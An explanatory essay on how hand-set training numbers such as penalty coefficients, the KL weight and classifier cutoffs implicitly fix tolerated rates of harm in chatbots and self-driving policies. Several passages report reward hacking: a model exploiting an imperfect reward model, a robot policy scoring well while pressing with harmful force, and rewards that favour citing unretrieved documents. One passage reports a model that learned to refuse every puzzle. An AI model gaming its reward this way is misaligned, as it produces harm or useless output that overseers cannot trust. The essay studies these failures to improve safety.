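# Tuning Parameters as Unstated Safety Requirements in AI Training

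## What are tuning parameters and safety requirements?

A tuning parameter is a number that developers set by hand to make the training or filtering of an AI model work well, unlike the billions of numbers inside the model, which the training process adjusts by itself. A safety requirement states how much of a particular harm is acceptable, in terms specific enough that someone can check whether it is met. For drinking water, a legal cap on lead is a safety requirement, while the dose of corrosion inhibitor that a treatment plant adds is a tuning parameter. The dose affects how much lead reaches the tap whether or not anyone has written down a cap.

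AI developers set numbers like that dose all the time. Some of them affect how often a chatbot explains how to make a poison or refuses a chemistry student's innocent question. A developer can set these numbers without ever stating a limit on how often either may happen.

### From base model to chatbot

A chatbot starts out as a base model, a program that has learned from a huge body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). A base model can continue text, but it does not reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous ones. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further, and the classic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version OpenAI used for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

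The work began with supervised training, in which a team of 40 contractors wrote example answers and the model learned to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. Next came the reward model, a second model that only scores answers. Contractors ranked alternative answers to 33,000 prompts, and the reward model learned to predict their choices. The predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is σ(R(A) − R(B)), where R is the score and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. A lead of one point means a predicted preference of 73%, and a lead of two points means 88%. The prediction depends only on the difference between scores, so a "reward point" has no meaning outside the reward model that produced it.

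In the last step, reinforcement learning, the chatbot wrote answers to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm made high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Without constraints, this step goes wrong, because the reward model only approximates human judgment and the chatbot drifts toward answers the reward model overrates. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists repeated text, sudden switches of language and well-laid-out but wrong mathematics among the symptoms. The usual remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the earlier model, called the reference model, and penalize the chatbot for moving away from it.

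Harm needs to be judged separately from helpfulness because an answer can be both helpful and harmful. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a chatbot that gives a complete, well-organized guide is more helpful than one that refuses. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected separate human judgments of helpfulness and harmfulness at the AI company Anthropic. They found that a scoring model trained mainly on one quality did much worse than chance at judging the other. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, therefore trained a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm. Their annotators labeled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, and the cost model learned to score harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below.

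In *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Lambert and Timbers (2026) describe how training recipes grew from a single pipeline in 2022 to training many specialist models and merging them into one, a practice that was spreading in 2026. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still used the penalty for drift in 2026. Lambert also notes that the developers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training, which is why many of the published numbers come from openly documented models, some of them several years old.

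Training for one purpose can greatly raise or lower a model's rate of harmful answers, as it did with Olmo 3, one of those open models. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured that rate after each training stage using SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a model ought to refuse. The base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time, and the instruction-following version gave them 3.0% of the time after supervised training. The rate then rose during direct preference optimization, which trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, and was 3.9% in the final model, after reinforcement learning. Other variants of Olmo 3 went through reinforcement learning without the supervised training first, and their rates ranged from 10.3% for the one trained on instruction following to 55.7% for the one trained on general tasks.

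### Filters around the finished model

Besides training a chatbot, developers place classifiers between it and its users. These are smaller or specialized models that sort text into harmful and harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a pair built at Anthropic. One checks the user's request before the chatbot answers. The other checks the answer as the chatbot produces it, estimating at every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If that estimate passes a set value, the system cuts the answer off.

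An application can do more than block requests. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents an openly released filter, gives the example of an application that might block a request outright if it is very likely to be seeking help with a cyberattack. A less certain case, such as one about regulated professional advice, might go to a stronger classifier or a human reviewer. Each of these responses needs a numerical threshold that determines when it applies.

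### Four kinds of number

Two of the numbers belong in the formula that reinforcement learning tries to maximize. In its simplest form, with a fixed weight on harm, the formula reads:

reward − (penalty coefficient × harm score) − (β × KL divergence)

The penalty coefficient sets how much helpfulness a point of harm cancels. At a value of 2, one point of harm cancels two points of helpfulness. The KL weight, written β, sets how strongly training penalizes drift from the reference model. KL divergence measures that drift using answers that the new model writes. It is the average, over those answers, of the logarithm of the answer's probability under the new model minus the same logarithm under the reference model. An answer that has become twice as likely contributes ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the two models behave identically, the divergence is zero. Touvron,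 Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, set β to 0.01 for Meta's two smaller chat models and to 0.005 for the two larger ones.

The same work contains the standard example of a refusal threshold. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, which scored each answer from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). Training used the safety score as the reward if an answer scored below 0.15 or if staff had already tagged the prompt as risky. Otherwise, it used the helpfulness score.

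After release, filters use a classifier cutoff for a similar purpose. The cutoff is the score above which a filter blocks or reroutes a request or an answer.

| Number | What it multiplies or compares | Unit | What moves when developers raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty coefficient | Multiplies the harm score that training subtracts from the reward | Reward points per point of harm score | Harm weighs more; the model gives up more helpfulness to avoid it |
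| KL weight (β) | Multiplies the KL divergence from the reference model | Reward points per nat | The model stays closer to the reference model, good habits and bad alike |
| Refusal threshold | Compared with an answer's safety score during training | Score from 0 to 1 | More answers count as unsafe, so training rewards caution more often |
| Classifier cutoff | Compared with the harm score of a request or answer in use | Score from 0 to 1 | The filter stops fewer items: more harm passes, and fewer innocent users meet a block |

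Raising a refusal threshold like Meta's makes a model more cautious, because Meta's score measures safety. Raising a classifier cutoff makes a filter more permissive, because a filter's score usually measures harm, so it is easy to get the direction backwards.

None of these parameters is measured in units of real-world harm. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that a penalty coefficient has no meaning on its own, since it only weighs one quantity against others that may have quite different units, and that a value suited to one model may fail on the next. Nobody can tell from a value such as 0.005 or 2 how many dangerous answers will reach users.

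### Counting a filter's mistakes

For a threshold or a cutoff, developers can at least count the results on a test set that people have fully labeled. Touvron and colleagues reported a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55 for their 0.15 threshold. The table below converts those figures into counts, assuming 1,000 unsafe and 1,000 safe answers. These totals are illustrative, not Meta's.

| | Flagged as unsafe | Not flagged | Total |
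|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | 550 | 450 | 1,000 |
| Safe answers | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier catches, here 550 of 1,000, or 55%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 550 of 618, or 89%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags, here 68 of 1,000, or 6.8%.

Precision depends heavily on how common unsafe answers are. Suppose the same classifier screens 10,000 answers, of which only 100 are unsafe. It still catches 55% of the unsafe answers, or 55, but it also flags 6.8% of the 9,900 safe ones, or about 673. Precision drops from 89% to under 8%, even though the classifier and threshold haven't changed. Recall and the false positive rate stay the same in this example, but they would also change if the new answers were harder to judge than those in the test set.

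### What a safety requirement has to say

A usable requirement has four parts: a harm, a way of measuring it, a limit, and the conditions under which the limit holds. The aims that developers train toward are usually much looser. Ouyang and colleagues wanted models that cause no physical, psychological or social harm to people or the environment, an aim that specifies kinds of harm but no measurement, limit or conditions. Bai and colleagues chose not to define "harmless" and let their crowdworkers interpret it "as they see fit". That was sensible for a study of whether a training method works, but the instruction "be harmless" is too vague to test a chatbot against.

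Here is one way to rewrite it:

> With its standard settings and filters on, the chatbot gives usable instructions in response to no more than 1% of a fixed set of 2,000 English prompts written to obtain instructions for making weapons. Instructions count as usable if at least two of three trained raters judge them to be.

The harm is weapons instructions, the measure is the raters' verdict, the limit is 1%, and the rest of the sentence sets the conditions. The test size is realistic. Touvron and colleagues had people judge their models on roughly 2,000 adversarial prompts, and warned that the results depended on the choice of prompts, the review guidelines and the individual raters. This requirement would have the same weaknesses. It also doesn't mention other languages, and it leaves some statistical questions open. One percent of 2,000 is 20 failures, but a tester who wanted 95% confidence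 that the true rate for prompts of this kind is below 1% could accept no more than 12.

People can object to every part of that sentence, which is its main advantage over "be harmless". According to Ramirez and colleagues, a stated level is a true or false claim about the model, so people can check, report and contest it, and anyone who relaxes it has to do so openly.

### When a parameter stands in for a requirement

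A tuning parameter stands in for a safety requirement when changing it affects how much harm gets through, nobody has stated how much harm is acceptable, and a developer can make the change as routine tuning.

A penalty coefficient with no limit beside it is the clearest case of a tuning parameter acting as an unstated safety requirement. Lowering it allows more harm, yet Ramirez and colleagues write that such a change "passes for hyperparameter tuning" (a hyperparameter is a tuning parameter). A team that set out to build a model with no unsafe answers can end up with one that gives a few in return for a modest gain in helpfulness, possibly without any record that anyone agreed to this. Whether the coefficient acts as a requirement also depends on how the team uses it. If the same team had adopted the 1% limit above and repeated the test after every change, the coefficient would just be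 a way to meet a requirement set elsewhere.

Parameters that fail the test are hard to find. Even batch size, the number of examples a model processes between adjustments, is a poor example of a harmless number, though engineers mostly choose it with speed, memory and stable training in mind. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) found that a better choice of ordinary training settings, including batch size, cut a model's unsafe answers to adversarial prompts from 16% to about 5%. That drop came from the settings jointly, so it does not show the effect of batch size alone.

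A cleaner example comes from methods that train a model against a stated limit and adjust the penalty weight automatically, raising it while the model exceeds the limit and lowering it once the model complies. Developers still choose a step size, which sets how fast the weight changes. The step size fails the test because the acceptable level is already stated. It also matters less than a fixed coefficient. In a small classification experiment by Ramirez and colleagues, 15 of the 20 step sizes tested brought the model to the same stated target. With the five smallest, the weight grew too slowly for the model to reach the target in the time allowed, and the shortfall was clear because there was a target to compare against.

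## How much harm does a penalty coefficient accept?

A penalty coefficient implies a tolerated risk of harm even when nobody has stated one, and simple arithmetic recovers it. Suppose an answer earns r points for being helpful and loses c points if it turns out to be harmful, while a refusal earns nothing. (Here c is the penalty coefficient times the harm score.) If the answer has a probability p of being harmful, answering earns r − pc on average. That beats refusing whenever

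p < r/c

With a helpfulness reward of r = 1 and a harm penalty of c = 20, the break-even probability of harm is 5%. Training on this reward pushes the model to answer requests with less than a 5% chance of harm and refuse riskier ones. If another team then doubles the helpfulness reward to 2 because the answers seem dull, the break-even probability rises to 10%, even though the penalty hasn't changed. Adding half a point for each refusal to the original rewards lowers the break-even probability to 2.5%.

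The ratio r/c caps the risk of each answer, but the average harm also depends on the mix of requests. Suppose that 90% of requests carry no risk and the rest carry a 4% risk each. A model with a 5% break-even probability answers all of them, and 0.4% of its answers are harmful. If risky requests grow to half of the total, the same model with the same coefficient gives harmful answers 2% of the time. So r/c is only an upper limit on the harm rate, and it holds only if the model estimates its own risks correctly.

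The break-even probability also depends on how often the cost model detects harm. If it misses half of the harmful answers, the expected penalty is 10 points instead of 20, and the actual break-even probability is 10%. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) describes a training experiment with random audits that likewise treats the expected penalty as the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. It compares fines of 50, 20 and 5 points at audit rates of 2%, 5% and 20% respectively, so the expected fine is always one point.

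### Whether models follow the arithmetic

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tested a version of this rule on language models in *Honesty over Accuracy*, with wrong answers as the harm. A correct answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost λ points. A wrong answer therefore scored 1 + λ points less than a correct one, so c is 1 + λ and the break-even chance of error is 1/(1 + λ). They trained copies of a small model on competition mathematics with different values of λ and counted the results on 2,538 problems.

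| Penalty λ | Break-even chance of error | Wrong answers, share of all problems | Correct answers, share of all problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 6.25% | 87.6% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 2.75% | about 63% |

As the rule predicts, errors fell when the penalty rose. The actual error rates are well below the break-even figures because most problems a model answers are much more likely to be answered correctly than the most doubtful one still worth answering. The first point of penalty removed almost half of the errors and lowered the share of correct answers by one percentage point, while λ = 10 lost correct answers on about a quarter of all problems.

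Putting the penalty in the prompt had no comparable effect. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models of 2025 that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer, and let them abstain. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and still got more than 10% of the questions wrong.

A model can have a break-even point without any instruction about penalties. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that one version of Qwen was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was 67.5%. Someone using the scoring rule above would choose that threshold if a wrong answer lost about twice as many points as a correct one gained.

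### The audit of learned driving

Researchers have applied this arithmetic to published reward functions for self-driving cars. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to teach a car to drive, mostly in simulators, and examines ten of them closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward and training setup, so Knox and colleagues wrote to the other research teams for the missing details.

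The reviewers began by comparing two trips, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. They could make the comparison for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those gave the crash a higher total than staying parked. The reward function published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gave 1 point for every meter of progress and took away 0.00002 points for total collision damage. The reviewers estimated that a car that crashed halfway along a one-kilometer route would collect 501 points, even after losing 2 for leaving its lane, while a parked car would get zero.

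For the remaining two, Knox and colleagues calculated an indifference point, the success rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected total. If G is the total reward for a trip and p the probability of arriving safely, the indifference point is the p that solves

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

The distance driven per collision at that point is

(p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a trip

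The fraction p/(1 − p) is the number of successful trips per crash, and the 0.5 accounts for the trip that ends in a crash, which covers half the distance.

Suppose a car earns 100 points for completing a 10 km trip, loses 50 for crashing, and gets 0 for staying parked. If p is the probability of completing the trip, driving and staying parked are equally good when 100p − 50(1 − p) = 0, which gives p = 1/3. The car can therefore crash on two trips out of three before staying parked becomes the better choice. If crashes happen halfway through a trip on average, three such trips cover 20 km and include two crashes, or one every 10 km. Raising the penalty tenfold, to 500 points, increases that distance to only 55 km. If the developers wanted no more than one crash per million kilometers, the car would have to complete about 100,000 trips per crash, and the penalty would need to be close to 10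 million points.

The values 100 and −50 are realistic. Knox and colleagues found them in a 2020 paper, and *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses the same pair. Both papers combine them with other reward terms.

LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds, had the strictest reward function in the audit. It subtracted at least 500 points for a collision, and more at higher speeds. In total, a crash at the system's average speed scored about −2,342 points, staying parked until time ran out scored −120, and a successful trip scored −31. (The appendix prints −515.71 for the crash, which leaves out the speed term, but the published result matches the full value.) The indifference point, where driving scores the same on average as staying parked, is a 96% success rate. Because the trips were only 40 meters long, that rate amounts to one collision per kilometer.

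The other concerned crossing an intersection. The car gained 1 point for success, lost 10 for a collision, and lost 0.01 for every fifth of a second. At the indifference point, 16.5% of attempts end in a collision. Much of that comes from the time penalty, since a car that waits out the 20-second limit loses a full point. If waiting carried no penalty, the figure would be 7.3%, so a penalty presumably meant to make the car hurry more than doubled the tolerated risk of a collision.

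The paper used US crash statistics to estimate how far human drivers travel per police-reported collision. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than a drunk 16–17-year-old's. Even LeTS-Drive's would score driving above staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that teenager.

To make these estimates, Knox and colleagues guessed some trip lengths and ignored discounting, the common practice of giving less weight to later rewards. One of the nine papers was about a racing game, where road safety standards don't apply. But the gap is a factor of 2,000 in the best case, so better estimates are unlikely to close it. A more serious limitation is that the audit measures the tolerance in the training signal, which may differ from the crash rate of a finished car with other safeguards.

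Small penalties are still in use. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving, −10 for hitting another vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. On these values alone, driving scores higher than staying parked unless more than 62% of trips end with the car hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. The full reward also has terms for speed, progress and smoothness, so the exact figure would differ. At the other extreme, *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases* (2025) suggests a collision penalty of −3,000. Even that penalty would accept a crash every 305 km in the 10 km example.

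### How the weights came about

The eight author teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards had all used trial and error. They wrote down a weighted sum, trained a car on it, watched how it drove, and adjusted the weights or terms until they were satisfied. The implied crash rate was a by-product that Knox and colleagues had to work out afterward.

A reward tuned this way may work only under the conditions in which it was tuned. Designers often test candidate rewards in short training runs, then train for much longer on the one they choose, without having seen how it behaves over that time. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found evidence of this overfitting in a controlled study that imitated how experts work. They also found that experts tend to compare individual moments, whereas the algorithm maximizes the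 total reward over the whole task.

One of the audited reward functions, by Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka, gave up to 5 points for each tenth of a second of driving and took away 10 for a collision. That penalty is twice the maximum reward for a tenth of a second, but less than 1% of the more than 1,200 points that good driving earns over a 25-second trip.

Language models now do some of this tuning. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, compares systems in which a language model writes a reward function, trains a simulated robot on it, reads the results and revises it. After the first attempts, the revisions mostly changed coefficients. One resulting policy, for scratching a patient's itch, scored well on the benchmark's own reward even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with over 3,000 newtons, enough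 to cause severe pain. The score hardly reflected that force, so tuning to raise the score would have done little to reduce it.

### The objection that the car would never drive

A penalty of 10 million is also a problem, because an untrained car crashes constantly. Almost any attempt to drive has a terrible expected total reward, so the algorithm correctly learns to stay parked. The car then gets no practice and never becomes good enough for driving to score better than staying parked. On this view, a low penalty helps the car learn, and it is a mistake to read it as a statement about how many crashes are acceptable.

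This problem also affects language models. Mohamadi and colleagues trained another small model on logic puzzles with several values of λ. Without a penalty, it got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. At λ = 20, a model with that error rate averages −2.36 points per puzzle, so answering "I don't know" to everything immediately improves its score, and the model trained with that penalty ended up doing this. The model trained at λ = 10 came close to the same outcome. Partway through training, it abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles, but by step 300 that was down to 10%, and it finished with under 1% wrong answers. Whether a penalty is too large for a model to learn from depends on how good the model already is.

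Knox and colleagues accept the difficulty but reject the conclusion. They would separate the true reward, which reflects the risk people would accept on a real road, from shaping, which adds or adjusts rewards to help a beginner learn. Training could start with a small collision weight and raise it to the true value as the driving improves, so that the final car is trained on the true reward. Starting from a car that already drives reasonably well would also help.

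Designers can also add hints without changing which behavior is best. As *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) explains, the designer gives every situation a value Φ and adds γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation) to each reward, where γ is the discount factor. A car that drives in a circle gains nothing from the hints, because any reward they add on one part of the circle is subtracted on the rest.

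The papers in the audit did not distinguish the true reward from rewards added as a teaching aid. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers rewarded habits, such as keeping to the center of the lane, as well as outcomes. Eight of those 13 were among the ten they studied closely, and none of the eight identified which part was the true reward. A low penalty may well have been a teaching aid in some of them, but a reader can't tell. If the designers never raise the penalty, the finished car has learned from the lenient version.

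### Calculating the penalty instead of tuning it

A developer who can state an acceptable risk can also use the rule p < r/c in reverse to calculate the penalty. United Nations University's *Why AI Keeps Making Up Facts* gives an example from one proposal for grading language models, in which a model is told to answer only if it is more than 75% confident because a mistake loses 3 points. The penalty follows from the threshold, since 0.75/0.25 = 3. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent rule for training, but warns that the rule provides an incentive without ensuring that the model can accurately estimate its chance of being right. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from a tolerated error rate among the answers given, finds the confidence threshold that keeps errors within that rate, and builds the reward around that threshold. This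 addresses the gap between limiting the risk of each answer and limiting the average error rate.

Knox and colleagues suggest measuring everything in money, so that no weights are needed. The US Department of Transportation valued the prevention of one statistical death at $11.6 million in 2020. At that price, a ride worth $20 would justify at most a 1 in 580,000 chance of killing someone. Many people would disagree with that valuation, but it is explicit, so they would know which number they disagreed with.

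Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, make a rival proposal, which is to calculate the penalty without asking anyone how much harm is acceptable. They look for the smallest penalty that guarantees that the best policy (the way of acting with the highest expected reward) also has the lowest achievable probability of ending in an unsafe state. They call it the Minmax penalty:

(lowest reward − highest reward) × D/C

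The first factor is the range of the ordinary rewards for a single step. D, the diameter, is the longest time any policy is expected to take to reach an ending. C, the controllability, is the smallest difference, on a scale from 0 to 1, that choosing one policy over another makes to the chance of a safe ending. If rewards range from −0.1 to 1, the longest expected route takes 50 steps and C is 1, the penalty is −1.1 × 50 = −55. If the choice of policy may change the chance of a safe ending by as little as one percentage point, C is 0.01 and the penalty is −5,500. This is why the driving example needs such a large penalty. When a crash is already very unlikely on any one trip, only a huge penalty makes the remaining difference in risk outweigh the ordinary rewards.

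D and C are hard to measure in practice, so the algorithm estimates the penalty during training from the best and worst totals it currently predicts. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without touching any hazards. Their method failed far less often than a standard algorithm and two others with an explicit limit of zero on harm, but it also collected less reward. In a simpler grid world, penalties that were too small produced unsafe behavior and very large ones slowed learning. The estimated penalty fell between the two.

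ROSARL acknowledges that its method covers only harms that end the task and treats them all as equally bad, so breaking a vase counts the same as hitting a baby. Its goal of minimizing harm is a larger problem for chatbots. A refusal ends a conversation safely, so the policy with the least possible harm refuses every request that carries any risk. ROSARL removes the guesswork from setting the penalty by fixing the tolerance for harm at the lowest achievable level. This makes sense for a robot near lava, but much less for a medical chatbot. Developers who want a level between zero and whatever tuning happens to produce still have to choose it, and some levels can't be reached with any fixed coefficient.

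### Audits of language-model rewards

Two works from 2026 apply tests like Knox and colleagues' first one to language models, checking before training whether a reward favors bad behavior. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines a reward that grades medical answers against a list of criteria. The researchers altered an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the scores changed. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test did not lower the score, because no criterion forbade it. In the terms used above, c is zero, so the reward does not discourage the recommendation, however likely the harm.

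Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *HERALD*, audited rewards for search agents, models that look up documents and cite them. They edited logged answers to break a single rule each and checked whether the edited version scored at least as well as the original. It always did when the reward counted only the final answer. A fuller reward penalized several kinds of cheating, but the direct penalty for citing a real document that the agent had never retrieved was only about 0.08 points, against a weight of 1.15 on answer quality. When the auditors picked the highest-scoring of up to eight such edits, the edited answer scored at least as well as the original in 6.7% of cases.

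They then added a dedicated penalty and varied its size. At 0.3 points the edits still succeeded in 4.0% of cases, at 0.6 points in 3.2%, and at 1.2 points in none of the 593 questions tested. Adding several more penalties made the reward easier to cheat again, raising the rate to 3.4%, even though each one penalized something undesirable. In some cases the original answer had already incurred one of the new penalties, and swapping the citation removed it, which offset the penalty for the violation.

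A sufficient penalty also had less effect in training than in the audit. Liu and colleagues trained one model with the 1.2-point penalty and one without. Citations became somewhat more accurate with the penalty, but the model still cited documents it had not retrieved about as often as before. This violation had occurred in only 18 of 58,368 training examples, so the penalty rarely applied.

Neither audit produces a figure like kilometers per collision. A developer can use either one to learn that a reward favors a particular violation, but not what rate of harm the reward would allow across real use. Knox and colleagues could calculate such a rate because crashes can be counted, and human crash rates were available for comparison. A similar calculation for a chatbot would need harm scores tied to countable events and an agreed rate for comparison.

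## Does the KL weight limit harm?

The KL weight, β, limits how far a model's answers drift from the reference model's. Drift can be harmful, harmless or an improvement, so β, unlike a penalty coefficient, doesn't translate into a tolerated rate of harm. To work out what a value of β implies, a developer also needs to know how often the reference model gives a harmful answer and how the reward model scores that answer.

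### What β does to each answer

Without a separate harm term, training maximizes

average reward − β × KL divergence

Suppose training has found the best possible balance. Shifting a little probability from one answer to another then gains nothing, so reward − β × ln(new probability/reference probability) must come out the same for every answer. Solving for the new probability gives

new probability = reference probability × exp(reward/β)/Z

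where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(reward/β) and then rescales. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), which contains a short proof, describes this as an exponential tilt of the original model.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The reference model gives the harmful one 0.1% of the time, and the reward model scores it 2 points higher than the harmless one, perhaps because it is more complete. At β = 1, that difference multiplies the odds of the harmful answer by e², or about 7.4. Halving β squares that factor to about 55, and halving β again raises the factor to almost 3,000.

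| β | Harmful share if its reward is 2 points higher | KL divergence in that case | Harmful share if its reward is 2 points lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.008 nats | 0.014% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.15 nats | 0.002% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 4.6 nats | 0.00003% |

Lowering the KL weight β from 0.5 to 0.25, which looks like ordinary tuning, raises the harmful share from one answer in twenty to three in four. If the reward model scores the harmful answer lower instead, the same change makes harm rarer. A low β makes training follow the reward model more closely, whether or not its scores are right. The calculation doesn't use the content of the answers, so every number in the table would be the same if the two answers were a formal greeting and a casual one.

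A developer who knew all the inputs could choose β to meet a harm limit. In this example, keeping the harmful share below 1% requires a β of at least 0.87. But a real chatbot has countless possible answers, and the dangerous ones are those the reward model overrates without anyone noticing. If the reference model already gave the harmful answer 1% of the time, no value of β would bring the share below 1% while the reward model scored that answer higher than the others.

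### Published values and the reasons for them

Touvron and colleagues, who set β at 0.01 or below for Llama 2, said they used the penalty because it made training more stable and reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores from the reward model but low ones from human evaluators. They also rescaled the rewards to balance them against the penalty.

With β at 0.01, the formula would multiply the odds of an answer with a 2-point lead by e^200, making the harmful answer in the example nearly certain. Training never got close to that point. Touvron and colleagues ran it for only 200 to 400 rounds and used held-out prompts to decide when to stop. At such low values of β, the stopping point matters at least as much as β.

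Published values of the KL weight, β, vary widely. *Reward Engineering for Generating Semi-structured Explanation* (2023) describes 0.1 as small and found that it led to reward hacking when training a model to produce structured explanations of arguments. *ReviewGuard* (2026) uses 0.1 for a model that helps with peer review, to balance reward against stable output. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tries 0.01 and 0.02. These values aren't directly comparable, because β is measured in reward points per nat. If a team multiplies all its rewards by ten and leaves β alone, the penalty becomes ten times weaker relative to the reward.

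*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model with a β of 0.001. Every 400 steps, DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model in training. Each replacement resets the measured drift to zero, so the penalty no longer limits the total distance from the original model. In the two-answer example, if every round ran to its optimum, four rounds at β = 1 with a new reference each time would reach 75%, the same as one round at β = 0.25.

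DeepSeek's team limited reward hacking with another tuning parameter, the number of training steps that used rewards based on human-style preferences. They used these rewards only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the last stage of reinforcement learning, because they had found that more steps with them could lead to reward hacking.

### Recipes that drop the penalty

Several open recipes from 2025 and 2026 set β to zero. *DAPO* (2025), an open system for training reasoning models, omits the KL penalty on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. It also replaces the reward model with a rule that gives 1 point for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else, since learned reward models are prone to reward hacking. *Olmo 3* (2025) calls removing the penalty common practice. It does so to allow less restricted updates, and reports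 that this caused neither over-optimization nor instability. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a weak penalty or none can improve performance in some domains, such as mathematics.

Most of these recipes limit how fast a model changes instead of how far it changes overall. Clipping, a widely used method, removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion between one batch of answers and the next. *DeepTool* (2026) combines clipping with a β of zero. DeepSeek-V3.2's training also excluded some low-scoring answers when the model had changed too much since producing them. *Kevin* (2025), which describes a model that writes code for graphics chips, reports that a β of 0.001 made the reward level off early. Capping the size of each update instead kept the model from producing nonsense.

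None of these restricts how far the model can drift in total. With a clipping range of 20%, a token's probability could rise from 0.1% to 75% in about 37 batches.

The stated reasons for the KL penalty concern performance and stability, not harm. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when the KL weight β is zero, the objective does not refer to the original model, so training may erase earlier abilities. *APO* (2025) found a milder tradeoff in models that handle images and text, which reasoned better without the penalty but did worse on general benchmarks.

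A model could also forget to refuse unsafe requests. The prompts for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning covered mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, but not safety. Even so, the instruction-following model's rate of unsafe answers rose by less than a percentage point after supervised training. One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, which tends to keep it near its starting point even without a penalty. Lambert describes experiments that support this, in which forgetting closely tracked the KL divergence from the original model. But Olmo 3's figures don't include a matching run with the penalty, so they can't show what difference it would have made.

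The case for dropping the KL penalty is weaker when the reward comes from a learned model, because the model being trained can exploit the reward model's mistakes. *Olmo 3* itself uses automatic checks for mathematics and code, but a language model as judge for chat. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that training against a smaller reward model became unstable after 350 steps, and that a set of techniques including the KL penalty extended stable training to 950 steps. With a reward model about ten times larger, training in that setup was stable without the penalty or the other techniques.

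### The penalty as early stopping

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when training optimizes a chatbot too strongly for an imperfect reward model's score. Having people judge every version would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller "proxy" reward models. They then trained chatbots to score well on a proxy and checked the results against the gold model.

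At first both scores rose. As the chatbot drifted further, the proxy score continued to climb while the gold score peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed the curve

gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

where a and b are constants fitted to each setup. According to this curve, a chatbot that drifts to about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak loses everything it gained. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more data, allowed more improvement before the decline.

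Gao and colleagues then varied the KL weight. At any given KL divergence, a chatbot trained with a penalty had a higher proxy score than one trained without one, but no higher gold score. The penalty stopped the chatbot from drifting further, much as ending the training early would have done. They warned that this result might be sensitive to other training settings. Their gold model measured general preference, so the experiment doesn't show at what KL divergence harmful answers become more common.

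A KL value also means different things for different methods. The researchers found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence to reach a similar proxy score than a simpler method did. The simpler method generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They also noted that small, well-targeted changes could substantially alter a model's behavior within a small KL budget. A team therefore can't assume that a KL divergence that is safe for one method is safe for another.

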